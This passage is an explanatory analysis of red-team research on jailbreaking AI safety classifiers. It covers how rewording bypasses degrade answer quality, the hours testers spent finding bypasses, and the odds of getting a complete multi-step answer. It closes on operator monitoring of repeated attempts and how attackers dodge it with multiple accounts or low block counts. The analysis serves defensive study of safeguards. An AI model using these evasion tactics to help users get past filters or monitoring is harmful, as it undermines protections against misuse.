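The first method would work poorly for a person who needs correct instructions and can't check them. The second preserved about half of the advantage, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers could find methods that preserve more. Neither method used a disguise that makes sense only together with the request, so it is unknown how much of the advantage that kind would preserve.

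Sharma and colleagues found another sign that getting past a filter can make the answers less useful. When they ran a sample of their testers' prompts on a model without safety training, only about 16% produced a harmful answer detailed enough to count. They suggest that the testers had changed the meaning of their questions while trying to get past the filter. In many of the highest-scoring reports, testers had rephrased a question until it seemed innocent or had drawn out a very long answer, and the researchers considered many of the resulting answers less useful than their scores implied.

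Ordinary rewording reduces a model's accuracy far less, and "brolly" should not reduce a capable model's accuracy at all. A semantic filter trained on synonyms and translations is likely to catch these rewordings. The rewordings it misses tend to be elaborate, and the loss of accuracy lowers their success rate, $r$ in the earlier formula $c(1-r)$.

The cost adds up when the user needs many answers. From their most successful tester, who got detailed answers to six of the ten questions, Sharma and colleagues assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step of a complicated process. If building an umbrella took ten steps and the chances were independent, a user would get detailed instructions for all of them with probability

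$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$$

This is an illustration, as the researchers say of their own model. Some steps may need only a partial answer, and a method that works for one step may work for the next, which would raise the chance considerably.

Finding a method takes time as well. Against the separate input and output classifiers, testers found four methods that got answers to all the target questions with at least half the usual detail. By their own count, this took an average of 27 hours per method. They found one such method against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The single serious weakness in the final system took 30 hours to find. These figures come from very few cases and measure only the first discovery, and someone using a published method may need only minutes.

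### Noticing repeated attempts

Testers of the final system made about 198,000 attempts to get past it in 1,736 hours, or 114 an hour. At that rate, 30 hours of work is about 3,400 attempts, and an operator who kept records could notice many of the failures. For this reason, Glukhov and colleagues recommend monitoring users and controlling access, and they treat the problem as one of computer security. Sharma and colleagues recommend monitoring for new methods and responding quickly when one appears.

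Neither group measured how well this works. A rough calculation suggests it could work well against people who use a single account. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless messages, and the operator reviews every account with at least five blocks in 1,000 messages. A harmless user would average 0.5 blocks. If the errors were independent, about 170 in a million such users would reach five.

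The errors are unlikely to be independent. A chemistry student often asks about chemistry, so a filter that misjudges one of the student's questions will probably misjudge others, and more harmless accounts would come up for review. Someone trying to get past the filter can open several accounts and stay below the limit on each. The operator also sees only the attempts the filter blocks, so a user whose first rewording succeeds leaves nothing to review.
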